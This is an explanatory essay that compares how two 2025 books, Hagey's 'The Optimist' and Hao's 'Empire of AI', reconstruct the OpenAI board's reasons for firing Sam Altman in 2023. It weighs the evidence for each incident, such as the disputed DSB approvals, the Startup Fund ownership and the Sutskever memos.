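# How Keach Hagey's "The Optimist" and Karen Hao's "Empire of AI" explain the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman

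## What had been said publicly about the firing, and what sources did the two authors have?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, and explained the decision in a few sentences. Altman got the job back five days later. Two books published on 20 May 2025 reconstruct the board's reasons. *The Optimist*, by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, is a biography of Altman. *Empire of AI*, by Karen Hao, a reporter who had covered OpenAI for years, is a critical history of the company. How much each book adds depends on what was already public and who was willing to talk to its author.

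### The firing and the return

A nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the company, and its board could dismiss the chief executive without investors' consent. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove another director in writing, without warning or a meeting. The board had six members that autumn. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever voted with these three to form a bare majority of four.

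The board fired Altman on a video call on Friday, named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive, and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned within hours. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming site Twitch. By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman, and 745 of some 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed. Altman returned under a deal struck on 21 November, with a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

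### What was public before the books

OpenAI (2023) gave the first explanation on the day of the firing, in a notice titled *OpenAI announces leadership transition*. After a "deliberative review process", the directors had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered their work. They gave no example. Most of the notice covers other matters, such as Murati's qualifications, the nonprofit's mission and the independent directors' lack of equity. The directors objected to what Altman had or had not told them and did not claim that OpenAI had built or released anything dangerous, so their complaint was narrower than much of the speculation that followed.

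Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, soon told staff in an internal memo that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance" or to the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* quoted the memo, in which Lightcap attributed the firing to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Lightcap was not on the board, so the memo is evidence of what senior managers understood that week but gives little insight into the four directors' reasoning.

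The new board then commissioned an inquiry. OpenAI (2023) announced that a committee of Taylor and Summers, both of whom had joined the board in the deal that restored Altman, had interviewed several law firms and picked two lawyers from WilmerHale. The lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, among them former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. WilmerHale published no report. OpenAI released a few paragraphs of summary from the committee in March 2024, in the same announcement that put Altman back on the board.

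According to that summary, a loss of trust between the old board and Altman led to the firing. The committee said the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. WilmerHale also criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

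If Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, the directors were free to keep him, but it does not follow that they were wrong to fire him, and according to the same sentence they had the discretion to do it. The committee also did not clear Altman of the original charge. WilmerHale concluded that the November notice accurately described the old board's decision and rationales, which means that the four directors really did think Altman had not been candid with them. The summary does not address whether they were right. 9to5Mac's *Sam Altman officially rejoins the OpenAI board after internal review* (2024) accordingly called the cause of the removal an unsolved mystery.

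Toner gave the first long account from a member of the old board. In an interview that The TED AI Show, a podcast, released on 28 May 2024, she said that Altman had for years kept the board from doing its job by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and in some cases "outright lying". She said that she could not share every example. These are the ones she gave:

- When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nobody told the board in advance. The directors learned about it on Twitter.
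- Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund carrying the company's name, while he "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
- On several occasions he gave the directors inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes that the company had. They therefore could not know how well those processes worked or what might need to change.
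- In autumn 2023 Toner published a co-written research paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of a rival, Anthropic. Altman then lied to other directors, she said, to try to push her off the board. This happened in late October, when the directors were already talking seriously about firing him.
- Mostly in October 2023, two executives told the directors that they could not trust Altman. They described a toxic atmosphere, used the phrase "psychological abuse", and said he was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI (artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches people across most intellectual work). They saw no prospect of his changing, and they sent screenshots and other documentation.

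Toner said that Altman could give an innocent-sounding explanation for each episode, but that after years of them, all four directors could no longer believe what he told them. Her argument is hard to rebut one episode at a time, since a good excuse for the ChatGPT launch does not explain the fund. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because its strength depends on how many such episodes there were, and Toner withheld some of them.

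Toner also said that the directors had told almost nobody but their lawyers because they expected Altman to do everything in his power to stop them as soon as he suspected anything. That expectation is at least a motive for the haste and secrecy that WilmerHale criticised. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported for Fortune that she disputed the theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. Hetzner also noted an op-ed in The Economist in which Toner and McCauley argued from their time at OpenAI that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pull of profit. The op-ed put a second former director on record, though more with a view about regulation than with testimony about events.

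Taylor replied for the company in a statement that the host of The TED AI Show read out at the end of the episode. In it he said he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting the matter, repeated WilmerHale's list of things that had not caused the firing, and pointed out that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement, but he did not answer any of her examples. On safety, WilmerHale's finding and Toner's account can both be true. Toner complained that Altman had misinformed the board about safety *processes*, which is a complaint about candour, and a board can lose trust in a chief executive over that without believing that any particular product is unsafe.

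Toner did not name the two executives, and said they had since tried to play down what they had told the board. The New York Times had already named two, Murati and Sutskever, in March 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024), which summarises the Times report, Murati had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and had taken her concerns to the board. She said Altman would win colleagues' support for his decisions and then undermine people who challenged him or who, in his view, took too long to decide. Sutskever raised similar concerns. The directors feared that if such senior executives left over Altman's behaviour, other talented staff would follow.

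Murati rejected this account within days, saying the newspaper's sources were former board members who wanted a scapegoat. She said the board had asked for her feedback on Altman and she had repeated what she had already told him directly. She denied ever supporting the firing and said she "fought the actions aggressively." Murati and the Times agree that she gave the board critical feedback about Altman before the vote, but they disagree about how that happened and what she meant by it. When she left the company that September, Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) repeated the Times' phrase for her part in the affair, a "pivotal role".

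By early 2025, an attentive reader knew the general nature of the directors' complaint but few of the details. Toner had given neither the date nor the content of any false statement about safety processes, and nobody had published the screenshots. Even if Altman had misled the board for years, the decision to act in November 2023 depended on what two executives had said a few weeks earlier, and one of the two people the press had identified denied wanting the outcome. Sutskever's role was even less clear, because he had cast the fourth vote, then signed the employees' letter three days later and said he regretted the decision. Reporters would have to fill these gaps mostly by getting people to talk.

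### Whom Hagey and Hao talked to

Altman cooperated with Hagey on the book. She conducted over 250 interviews, according to the book's library description, or "more than two hundred", according to her publisher's British page. She spoke to Altman's relatives, friends, former teachers and mentors, to people who had founded companies or worked with him, and to investors and start-ups he had backed. She also spent hours with him. Tim Wu, reviewing the book for The New York Times, described it as critical despite Altman's cooperation.

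Hao reported from the outside, and Altman would not speak to her. Hendrix (2025) cited her totals in *Decolonizing the Future*, an interview with her for Tech Policy Press. She conducted 300 interviews with around 260 people and used correspondence and documents, in addition to her seven years of reporting for MIT Technology Review, The Wall Street Journal and The Atlantic. Ninety of the interviewees worked or had worked at OpenAI, and another 40 came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI.

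Hao told Mashable, in *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), that OpenAI at first agreed to cooperate, then discussed terms with her for almost six months before reversing its position. During the talks she hesitated to approach employees on her own, and she began to wonder whether OpenAI was sincere or was offering interviews only to limit whom she contacted. When time ran short, she started emailing people inside the company directly. Her theory is that this annoyed OpenAI enough for it to decide against cooperating, since it had other books to choose from. Altman later said publicly that the company had taken part in only two books, one of them Hagey's. This is Hao's side of the negotiation, and she says her explanation of the company's motives is a guess.

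The number of interviews is a poor guide to how much either author could learn about the board's decision. Hagey's 250 interviews cover Altman's childhood in St. Louis, his first start-up and his years running the start-up investor Y Combinator, as well as OpenAI. Hao's 260 interviewees include a Kenyan worker who sorted abusive text for OpenAI's content filters and Chilean activists fighting a Google data centre. Only 130 came from OpenAI and other AI companies, and most of the rest presumably had nothing to say about the firing. Even an employee who signed the letter in November 2023 did not necessarily know more about the board's reasons than a newspaper reader.

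### What access does to a story

The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, a joint review of the two books, describes *The Optimist* as what "could be called the authorised version", though no hagiography. An author who spends hours with a subject, and is introduced to the subject's family and friends, risks bias from hearing that person's motives explained sympathetically and at length. The reviewer thought this showed in Hagey's tendency to attribute Altman's bad-looking conduct to a dislike of conflict and to Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things.

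But access also let Hagey test allegations by taking them to Altman and hearing his answers. If a damaging story still appears in her book, the person best placed to rebut it at least had the chance to do so.

Hao's position was roughly the reverse, since OpenAI declined to cooperate with her. The Economist's reviewer wrote that being kept at arm's length gave her account "more bite". People who talk to a reporter after their employer has declined to cooperate are self-selected, and are probably more likely to be disappointed or alarmed than the staff as a whole. As Hetzner recounted, Vox revealed in May 2024 that former employees who disparaged OpenAI risked losing equity they had earned, though Altman said the company had never taken any back. A rule like that keeps mild critics quiet, so those who do talk are loyalists or people angry enough to accept the risk. Hao told Mashable that losing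 the company's participation made it harder to reflect its perspective accurately, but also pushed her to report more aggressively.

Hao also had a thesis about the AI industry. She says she set out to write about it as a new form of empire and only later chose OpenAI as the way to tell that story. The Economist's reviewer found the comparison with colonial empires overdone, but Hao's account of what a director heard in October 2023 doesn't depend on that comparison.

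### Why agreement between the books proves less than it seems to

According to The Economist, both books report that Altman's top lieutenants and the board lost trust in him because he told them conflicting stories and did not give straight answers about his and OpenAI's investments. The two authors were placed very differently, but their agreement is strong corroboration only if they learned this from different people, and very few people were in a position to know. Toner said that the directors confided in almost nobody except their legal team, which leaves four directors, two executives and some lawyers, who seldom talk. Although the two books draw on five hundred interviews between them, their accounts on this point could come from the same three or four people.

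Suppose, for illustration, that any one informant has a one-in-five chance of getting a given episode wrong. If Hagey and Hao heard about it from different people, each with separate knowledge of it, the chance that both informants were wrong is one in twenty-five, and the chance that both were wrong in the same way is smaller still. If Hagey and Hao heard about it from the same person, the chance of error stays at one in five, however many other people they interviewed.

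The earlier record may have the same weakness. If Murati was right that former directors were behind the Times report of March 2024, then that report and Toner's interview two months later were not independent, because both came from members of the old board, who had reputations to defend.

Some evidence avoids the problem. One kind is an admission against the speaker's own interests, such as Murati's acknowledgement that she had given the board feedback about Altman. Another is documents written before the firing, when nobody knew how it would turn out. These include the Sutskever memos, two documents about Altman and Brockman that Sutskever sent to the independent directors that autumn. But Sutskever was one of the four people who voted to fire Altman, and the memos are still his version of events.

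## What do the books say the directors had found out for themselves?

When Sutskever sent his memos in autumn 2023, the independent directors' doubts about Altman had been growing for most of a year. According to Hagey, they had discovered several of Altman's omissions and false statements without help from Sutskever or Murati. If so, their distrust was not based only on what two executives with grievances told them.

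Hagey published much of this material in an excerpt in The Wall Street Journal in late March 2025, about seven weeks before the book. Zvi Mowshowitz listed the excerpt's main claims in *OpenAI #12*. Mowshowitz is a blogger who had decided soon after the firing that Altman deserved it, so his wording may be biased, but most of the facts he lists also appear in more neutral summaries. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, which covers both books, Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book and often adds to it. The review does not compare the books incident by incident, so the details of each episode rest on Hagey's account.

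### The launch of ChatGPT

According to Hagey, Altman did not tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner had already said this publicly in her 2024 interview. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she repeated it under oath in May 2026.

The ChatGPT launch is the best-known of the incidents and probably the weakest evidence of dishonesty. Altman said nothing false, and chief executives do not normally clear every product with their directors. OpenAI also presented ChatGPT as a research preview, built on a type of model it already sold to developers, and hardly anyone there expected it to become a mass product. Toner used the launch mainly to illustrate a different complaint, reported by Silicon UK, that the board felt it had no effective oversight of the company.

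### What the Deployment Safety Board was for

Two other incidents from that winter involve the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which was separate from the board of directors and which OpenAI and Microsoft ran jointly to review models before release. Judging by the disputes about it, the DSB had to approve more than new models. Altman treated changes to GPT-4 as needing its approval, and a trial of GPT-4 in a single country also needed it. Microsoft's involvement made sense because it put OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could release something unsafe.

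The directors had good reason to rely on the DSB. Toner and McCauley were frustrated that they lacked the technical depth to judge how risky the GPT models were, according to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarizes a technology talk show that covered Hagey's excerpt. (The digest misspells several names, so its finer details may be wrong.) Even without that expertise, directors could ask whether the DSB had approved a model, and they usually got the answer from Altman.

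A false "yes" does more damage in this arrangement than silence, because directors who are told that a review went well have no reason to ask about it, as they might if they had heard nothing. Once they catch one false "yes", they have to wonder whether any of the earlier ones were false too. In her 2024 interview, Toner called a board's position "totally impossible" when it distrusts a chief executive who is "your main source of information about the company" (quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*).

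### The three GPT-4 enhancements

In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of Hagey's excerpt. TBPN Digest adds that Toner asked for the documentation and found that the DSB had approved only one.

This incident is the clearest case against Altman. Toner checked a specific claim of his against the record, so her finding doesn't depend on anyone's impression of his character or on a private conversation. It still does not prove that he lied. Someone may have told him that all three reviews were finished, or he may have confused approvals he expected with approvals he had. But even if he made an honest mistake, he was wrong about two of the three enhancements, and the directors would not have known if Toner had taken his word for it.

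The episode also seems to have first become public in 2025. It is presumably one of the inaccurate reports about safety processes that Toner had mentioned in 2024 without giving details.

### The test in India

Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before OpenAI had released the model and without the DSB's approval. Altman did not mention the test at a board meeting he attended. An independent director, whom the published summaries do not name, heard about it from an employee after the meeting, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

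The summaries disagree about how much of this was Altman's fault. Mowshowitz writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to go ahead. Windows Central and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* both say that Microsoft skipped the review and Altman failed to report it. That is a lesser charge, and it assumes he knew about the breach during the meeting. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025) says OpenAI itself released GPT-4 "without full board approval". This is probably a garbled version of the DSB story, since the other summaries mention nothing similar.

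They also disagree about how much harm the test could have done. Mowshowitz says the Indian chatbot was "Sydney", the erratic persona that made Bing notorious in early 2023. He argues that text about its behaviour entered the training data of later models and may have affected them permanently. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a former OpenAI employee, Campbell, testified at the 2026 trial that the model posed no huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

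Campbell's version is easier to defend, and it is enough to explain the directors' alarm. A safety review that Microsoft could skip without consequences would offer little protection against a dangerous model. The directors had also learned of the breach only because an employee spoke up, so they could not tell how many other breaches they had not heard about.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. Hagey's 2025 book added an account of the board meeting and what Altman did not mention there.

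### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI launched its Startup Fund at the end of 2021 with $175 million from Microsoft and other investors to back young AI companies. In the summer of 2023, a director learned by chance that something was odd about where the fund's profits went. The board took months more to establish that Altman himself owned the fund, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, which describes those months as a period of "obfuscation".

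Accounts differ on what was odd about the fund. Al-Sibai writes that it was not paying out to its "intended investors", which sounds as if Microsoft and the other backers had lost money. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* explains more clearly that people who had invested in OpenAI would see none of the fund's profits, because the fund belonged to Altman and not to the company. The fund nevertheless used OpenAI's name and presumably benefited from its reputation.

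Investors put up a venture fund's capital, and a separate entity called the general partner chooses the investments and runs the fund, usually in return for a share of the profits. Non-GAAP's *OpenAI Startup Fund* describes the general partner here as responsible for the fund's day-to-day business and liable for its debts. Altman could therefore own the fund, in the sense of legally controlling it, without owning the money in it or receiving anything. He told the directors that he did not benefit. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's account, he also said that the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons.

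OpenAI gave a slightly different explanation in public, saying that Altman's name was on the fund because this was the quickest way to get started given the company's unusual structure, and that he had no financial interest in it. Altman handed over control in spring 2024. The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund* reports that control went to Ian Hathaway, who had helped manage the fund since 2021, and that the fund's gross assets had by then grown to more than $325 million.

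Speed and tax may both have been reasons, and Hathaway's role supports the claim that Altman's ownership was a formality. "Temporary" is harder to accept, because the arrangement lasted more than two years and ended only after the press reported on it. If Hathaway was there from the start, it's unclear why the fund had to stay in Altman's name for so long.

None of this shows that Altman made money from the fund, but Toner's complaint that he had kept his ownership from the board doesn't depend on whether he did. His explanation might well have satisfied the directors if he had given it in 2021.

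Much of this was public before the books came out. The Information was the first to report that Altman owned the fund, The New York Times reported that some directors had worried about his use of it, and Toner raised the matter in 2024. Hagey added the tax explanation and reported that the discovery happened by chance and that getting an answer took months.

### Six directors and the empty seats

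The board began 2023 with nine members. Three left that year and were not replaced: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Mowshowitz counts all three as Altman's allies and is baffled that Altman let them leave without installing others, since the three had formed a majority with him and Brockman.

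According to TBPN Digest, the remaining directors spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to add to the board, while Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates whom Toner and McCauley wanted. One of these was apparently Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

The vote count explains part of the deadlock. A board of six needs four votes for a majority. If Sutskever sided with Altman and Brockman, as he probably would have for much of 2023, each camp had three votes and neither could appoint anyone. But if the year-long figure is right, the argument started when the board still had nine members, so the even split cannot fully explain it. Altman and Brockman may have thought the candidates were wrong for the job.

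The Decoder reports that Altman thought some directors lacked experience and found their responsibilities intimidating. Toner and McCauley had a somewhat similar worry about their own technical depth. Both sides apparently thought the board needed more expertise, but they disagreed about what kind and who should bring it.

Control of the board was also at stake. In a comment that Willison (2023) reposted on 22 November, days after the firing, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that Toner's departure would give Altman a temporary majority, because he, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three of the five remaining votes. In Gwern's account, Altman could then appoint a friendly director, and then more, until his majority was permanent. Gwern was an outsider reasoning from the vote count, who could identify what Altman stood to gain from Toner's departure but couldn't know whether he was seeking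 it.

### Toner's paper and what McCauley had not said

Toner's October 2023 paper rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's and suggested that OpenAI had fuelled the hype around AI. The Decoder reports that Altman confronted her over this and then talked to other directors one by one about replacing her. The New York Times had covered the quarrel soon after the firing. According to Futurism's account of that report, Altman had raised the question of whether Toner should leave the board.

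According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of her paper criticising OpenAI. McCauley hadn't said that. A chief executive is entitled to object to a director's published criticism and to lobby for her replacement, but Altman made a false claim while doing so. Mowshowitz attributes the phrase "most egregious lie" to Hagey and thinks this incident alone was enough to justify firing Altman.

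McCauley's supposed opinion would have mattered a great deal to Sutskever. Altman needed four of the six votes to remove Toner, and he could count on his own and Brockman's. If Sutskever believed that McCauley was also willing to remove her, he would have concluded that his own vote was the fourth, and that even one of the independent directors no longer supported Toner.

When the directors talked to each other, they realised that Altman had misrepresented some of them as favouring Toner's removal. According to The Decoder's summary, Altman's defence is that he had been "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and that the discussions were a "very normal and healthy boardroom debate". That adequately explains the lobbying, but it explains the remark about McCauley only if he had honestly misread something she said, for instance by taking mild criticism of the paper as a wish to see Toner removed.

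Hao judges Altman more harshly, writing in a passage quoted by Transformer that "bit by bit" he was "trying to cloud their visibility" so that the board could never check him. The incidents of winter 2022 could have happened without such a plan, because a busy chief executive who regarded his board as a formality might have behaved in much the same way. The remark to Sutskever is harder to explain as carelessness, because it concerned a colleague's opinion on a question still being decided and favoured the outcome Altman wanted.

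Altman's reported remark about McCauley is also less well documented than the three enhancements. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that Altman had falsely claimed McCauley wanted Toner off the board, and Hagey later identified Sutskever as someone he had told. The evidence for what Altman said is therefore largely Sutskever's memory of a conversation, and McCauley could confirm only that she had never held that view. Sutskever was not a neutral witness, because by late October, when the directors learned of the remark, he was already talking to the independent directors about removing Altman.

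## What do the books say Sutskever and Murati told the directors?

The incidents that the independent directors uncovered themselves mostly involved Altman misleading the board. Sutskever and Murati could tell them how he treated the people who worked for him, which outside directors seldom see. According to Transformer, Hagey shows that these two executives, not the independent directors, set the removal in motion.

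### Two promises about research

In Hagey's account, Sutskever turned against Altman over a dispute about Sutskever's job. Altman had promised Sutskever that he could set the direction of OpenAI's research, and had promised the same to Jakub Pachocki, another research leader. Mowshowitz, summarising Hagey, writes that the company lost months of productivity as a result and that Sutskever then started looking for a way to replace Altman.

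Hao tells the story from Murati's side, according to a retelling of her book in the Chinese business magazine China Entrepreneur (中国企业家杂志), *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Murati and Sutskever had agreed on how to divide duties between Sutskever and Pachocki, and she asked Altman to stick to the agreement when he talked to Pachocki. After hearing from Murati, Pachocki went to Altman, who told him something different.

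A chief executive who hates disappointing people might make two incompatible promises without meaning to deceive anyone. That explanation is less plausible in Hao's version, because Murati had asked Altman beforehand to give a particular answer. But the New York Times reported in December 2023 that Sutskever had threatened to quit after Pachocki's promotion, so he formed at least part of his opinion of Altman during a fight over his own authority.

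### What Murati told Toner

Sutskever raised his complaint with the board indirectly. According to Al-Sibai's account of Hagey's excerpt, he called Toner, which he rarely did, avoided saying what he thought, and suggested that she talk to Murati.

Murati was well placed to judge Altman because, as Hao describes it, she acted as a translator between him and the researchers. She explained to him what they could and couldn't build, then had to get them to meet his new demands. She told Toner that Altman made different commitments to different people, so an arrangement the managers had struggled to reach could change after one private conversation. In Hagey's harsher version, Murati said Altman would first tell people whatever would get them to do what he wanted, and if that failed he would "undermine you or destroy your credibility". The New York Times had attributed much the same complaint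 to her in March 2024.

One of Murati's more concrete complaints was that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. Brockman also chaired the board, so Murati was supposed to manage someone who helped decide whether Altman, her own boss, kept his job. According to Transformer, Altman left the conflict unresolved, and Sutskever separately accused Brockman of a pattern of "bullying".

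Murati gave Altman critical feedback about all this. He responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings for weeks, until Murati said she would not share the feedback with the board.

If Hagey is right, the arrangement ended when Altman got a senior executive to promise that she would keep criticism of him from the directors, whose job was to assess him. That is more damaging than having a third person in the room after a complaint, which is not sinister and which some companies would recommend. The directors already suspected that he controlled what they heard about OpenAI, and now an executive was telling them how he had tried to do it. The evidence is thin because only three people attended those meetings and the directors got the story from one of them.

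### From conversations to memos

After Toner spoke to Murati, Sutskever told Toner that he had similar concerns. He "was terrified of what would happen if Altman found out", Hagey writes in a passage that Transformer quotes. The directors told Sutskever that they, too, had been worried, in their case that Altman was using him to test their loyalty. This was a reasonable worry, since Sutskever had been Altman's ally on the board for years.

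Al-Sibai writes that Sutskever had been waiting years for the right moment to persuade the board to fire Altman. Mowshowitz writes that Sutskever started looking for a replacement at the time of the Pachocki dispute, which was much more recent. Perhaps Sutskever had long disliked Altman but only made a plan to remove him in 2023. If Al-Sibai is right, though, Sutskever had made up his mind long before he gathered most of his evidence, and the directors should have taken that into account.

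Hao reports that Sutskever told the three independent directors he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which quotes from her adaptation of the book in The Atlantic. Toner had said in 2024 that two executives thought Altman was the wrong person to lead OpenAI to AGI, and Hao named one of them and quoted him. The remark is a judgement of Altman's character, so the directors could not check it as they had checked the DSB approvals, and could only decide how much weight to give the chief scientist's opinion.

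Sutskever himself checked one of Altman's statements, that another director wanted Toner gone. According to China Entrepreneur, he asked that director, evidently McCauley, and she denied it. She said she had not read Toner's paper at that point and had only suggested that Altman speak to Toner directly. This makes it harder to believe that Altman had merely mistaken her criticism of the paper for a wish to remove Toner.

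The directors considered steps short of firing Altman. In Hao's account, Toner proposed giving him more specific goals and reviewing his performance after a year. Sutskever objected that Altman would meet the goals and the management problems would remain. The directors also discussed having Brockman leave the board. These details count against the idea that the independent directors had been looking for a pretext to get rid of Altman all along.

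Sutskever put his case in the two memos on Altman and Brockman. Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey describes dozens of examples of alleged lies and other toxic behaviour by Altman, most backed by screenshots from Murati's Slack account. The independent directors received the documents as long PDFs, through a Gmail feature that makes messages expire.

The published summaries differ on who documented Altman's conduct and who sent the files. Al-Sibai writes that Sutskever and Murati both sent them, but in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn questioning in October 2025, Sutskever says that he did. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* names Toner as a third person documenting Altman's conduct. That would mean she both gathered evidence and judged it, but in the other accounts Sutskever and Murati did the collecting.

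Sutskever did not think any single item was decisive, according to China Entrepreneur. The directors' case rested on the number of incidents. In their 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz likewise describe memos by Sutskever and others as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

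But the dozens of examples could have come from only a few people, and if most of the screenshots came from Murati, she chose which conversations the directors saw. However, Hao also writes that several senior executives described Altman's behaviour as abuse and manipulation, and that most of them stressed his lack of honesty. Transformer, which quotes the passage, does not name the executives. If they came to this view separately, the directors had much better grounds than the word of two unhappy colleagues.

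### GPT-4 Turbo

The summaries of Hagey's excerpt give the most detail about an example involving GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in early November 2023. OpenAI had to decide whether a variant of an existing model needed its own DSB review. Altman told Murati that the legal department had said it did not. Murati asked the head of the department, who said he had not told Altman that. Windows Central reports that Altman's claim appears in one of the screenshots from Murati's Slack.

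This was a safety matter because the DSB might not have looked at the model at all if Murati had taken Altman's word. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise harshly critical of Altman, thinks skipping the review would not have been a crazy decision. One can argue that a second review would have found little, because Turbo was a version of a model OpenAI had already released. But any change to a model may arguably change how it behaves, and companies find out by testing the model.

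Altman was free to make the first argument to Murati, and she could have answered with the second. By citing the lawyers, he made it seem that people with more authority on the question had settled it. The episode therefore also raised a concern about honesty, even if GPT-4 Turbo was safe. He did something similar to Sutskever when he cited McCauley's supposed opinion of Toner. Both times, Altman attributed a convenient view to someone outside the conversation, and the listener asked that person, who denied it.

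The screenshot shows what Altman wrote to Murati, so nobody has to rely on her memory of that, but it doesn't show what the lawyer had told Altman. Altman may have taken a vague answer as a yes, or talked to someone else in the department. The directors could have asked the lawyer. Sutskever evidently had not, since he conceded in his deposition that he knew of the matter only from Murati.

### The vote and the silence

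The four directors voted by video call on 16 November. That evening they told Murati what they had decided and asked her to become interim chief executive. She accepted, according to China Entrepreneur, and said she was confident she could explain the change to the other executives and to Microsoft. The directors thought OpenAI would keep running without Altman because Murati already handled much of the daily work. They also expected the company's reputation to attract a good successor.

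About two hours after the announcement, OpenAI held a meeting for all staff. Murati read out an employee's question about whether a specific event had led to the decision. Sutskever replied that he couldn't give details. The staff did not know that Murati had supplied many of those details herself.

Hagey explains the directors' silence largely by their wish to protect Murati. In a passage that the blogger Manton Reece reproduces, Hagey writes that they felt they could not reveal that some of their most detailed evidence had come from Murati. The directors "had banked on Murati calming employees while they searched for a CEO", but she was instead leading a revolt. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives met with the directors and gave them thirty minutes to explain the firing or resign, saying the whole executive team would quit otherwise. In Hao's account,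 Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding Altman's return.

By then, the directors could not fully answer the executives' question without exposing Murati, who was asking it. The less they explained, the more reason she had to side with her colleagues. Time magazine had reported part of this in December 2023, writing that the directors misjudged the reaction inside OpenAI because senior leaders had brought them complaints about Altman.

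But protecting Murati explains only part of the directors' silence. As Mowshowitz points out, it doesn't explain why they didn't tell Murati their reasons, even while asking her to take over. It also doesn't explain why they withheld what they had found out on their own. Toner could have described the DSB approvals, and any of the directors could have described Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund, without mentioning Murati. Two or three examples that Friday might not have saved the decision, but they would have given employees something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman.

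Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, report that Hao puts much of the responsibility for the failure on Sutskever and Murati, who apparently acted too slowly and did not win over other key executives. WilmerHale had faulted the directors for acting too fast. The two criticisms are compatible, because the directors rushed the decision and left almost no time to build support for it. But canvassing executives would have raised the risk of Altman finding out. Sutskever was the first to waver. Hao writes that he began to plead with the other directors to reconsider when faced with the possible collapse of the company.

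### What the authors think the firing was about

Hagey and Hao agree on most of the events. Both describe the conflicting messages about Pachocki's role, Murati's conversations with Toner, the screenshots and the directors' reliance on Murati. Only summaries of Hagey's book mention the head of human resources, Brockman bypassing Murati, the disappearing email and the fear that Sutskever was a spy. The remark about the button, the twelve-month proposal and Sutskever's visit to McCauley come from accounts of Hao's book. These differences may only reflect what each summary had room for. Wikipedia's article on Hao's book states that she and Hagey relied on similar sources, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

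The books differ more on what these events meant. In Hao's account, Sutskever had come to believe by mid-2023 that Altman's behaviour was damaging both parts of OpenAI's mission by slowing research and "eroding any chance at making sound AI-safety decisions", as Slashdot quotes her. Hao attributes this to people familiar with Sutskever's thinking. The Pachocki dispute is an obvious example of the first problem and GPT-4 Turbo of the second.

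Sutskever complained about slow research because he feared that OpenAI might fail to reach AGI at all. But by then he was also spending half his time on safety, and he told a group of new researchers that the company would build a bunker before releasing AGI. People around him thought he was both a "boomer" and a "doomer". Hao uses these labels for the people who expect AI to bring utopia and the people who expect it to end humanity.

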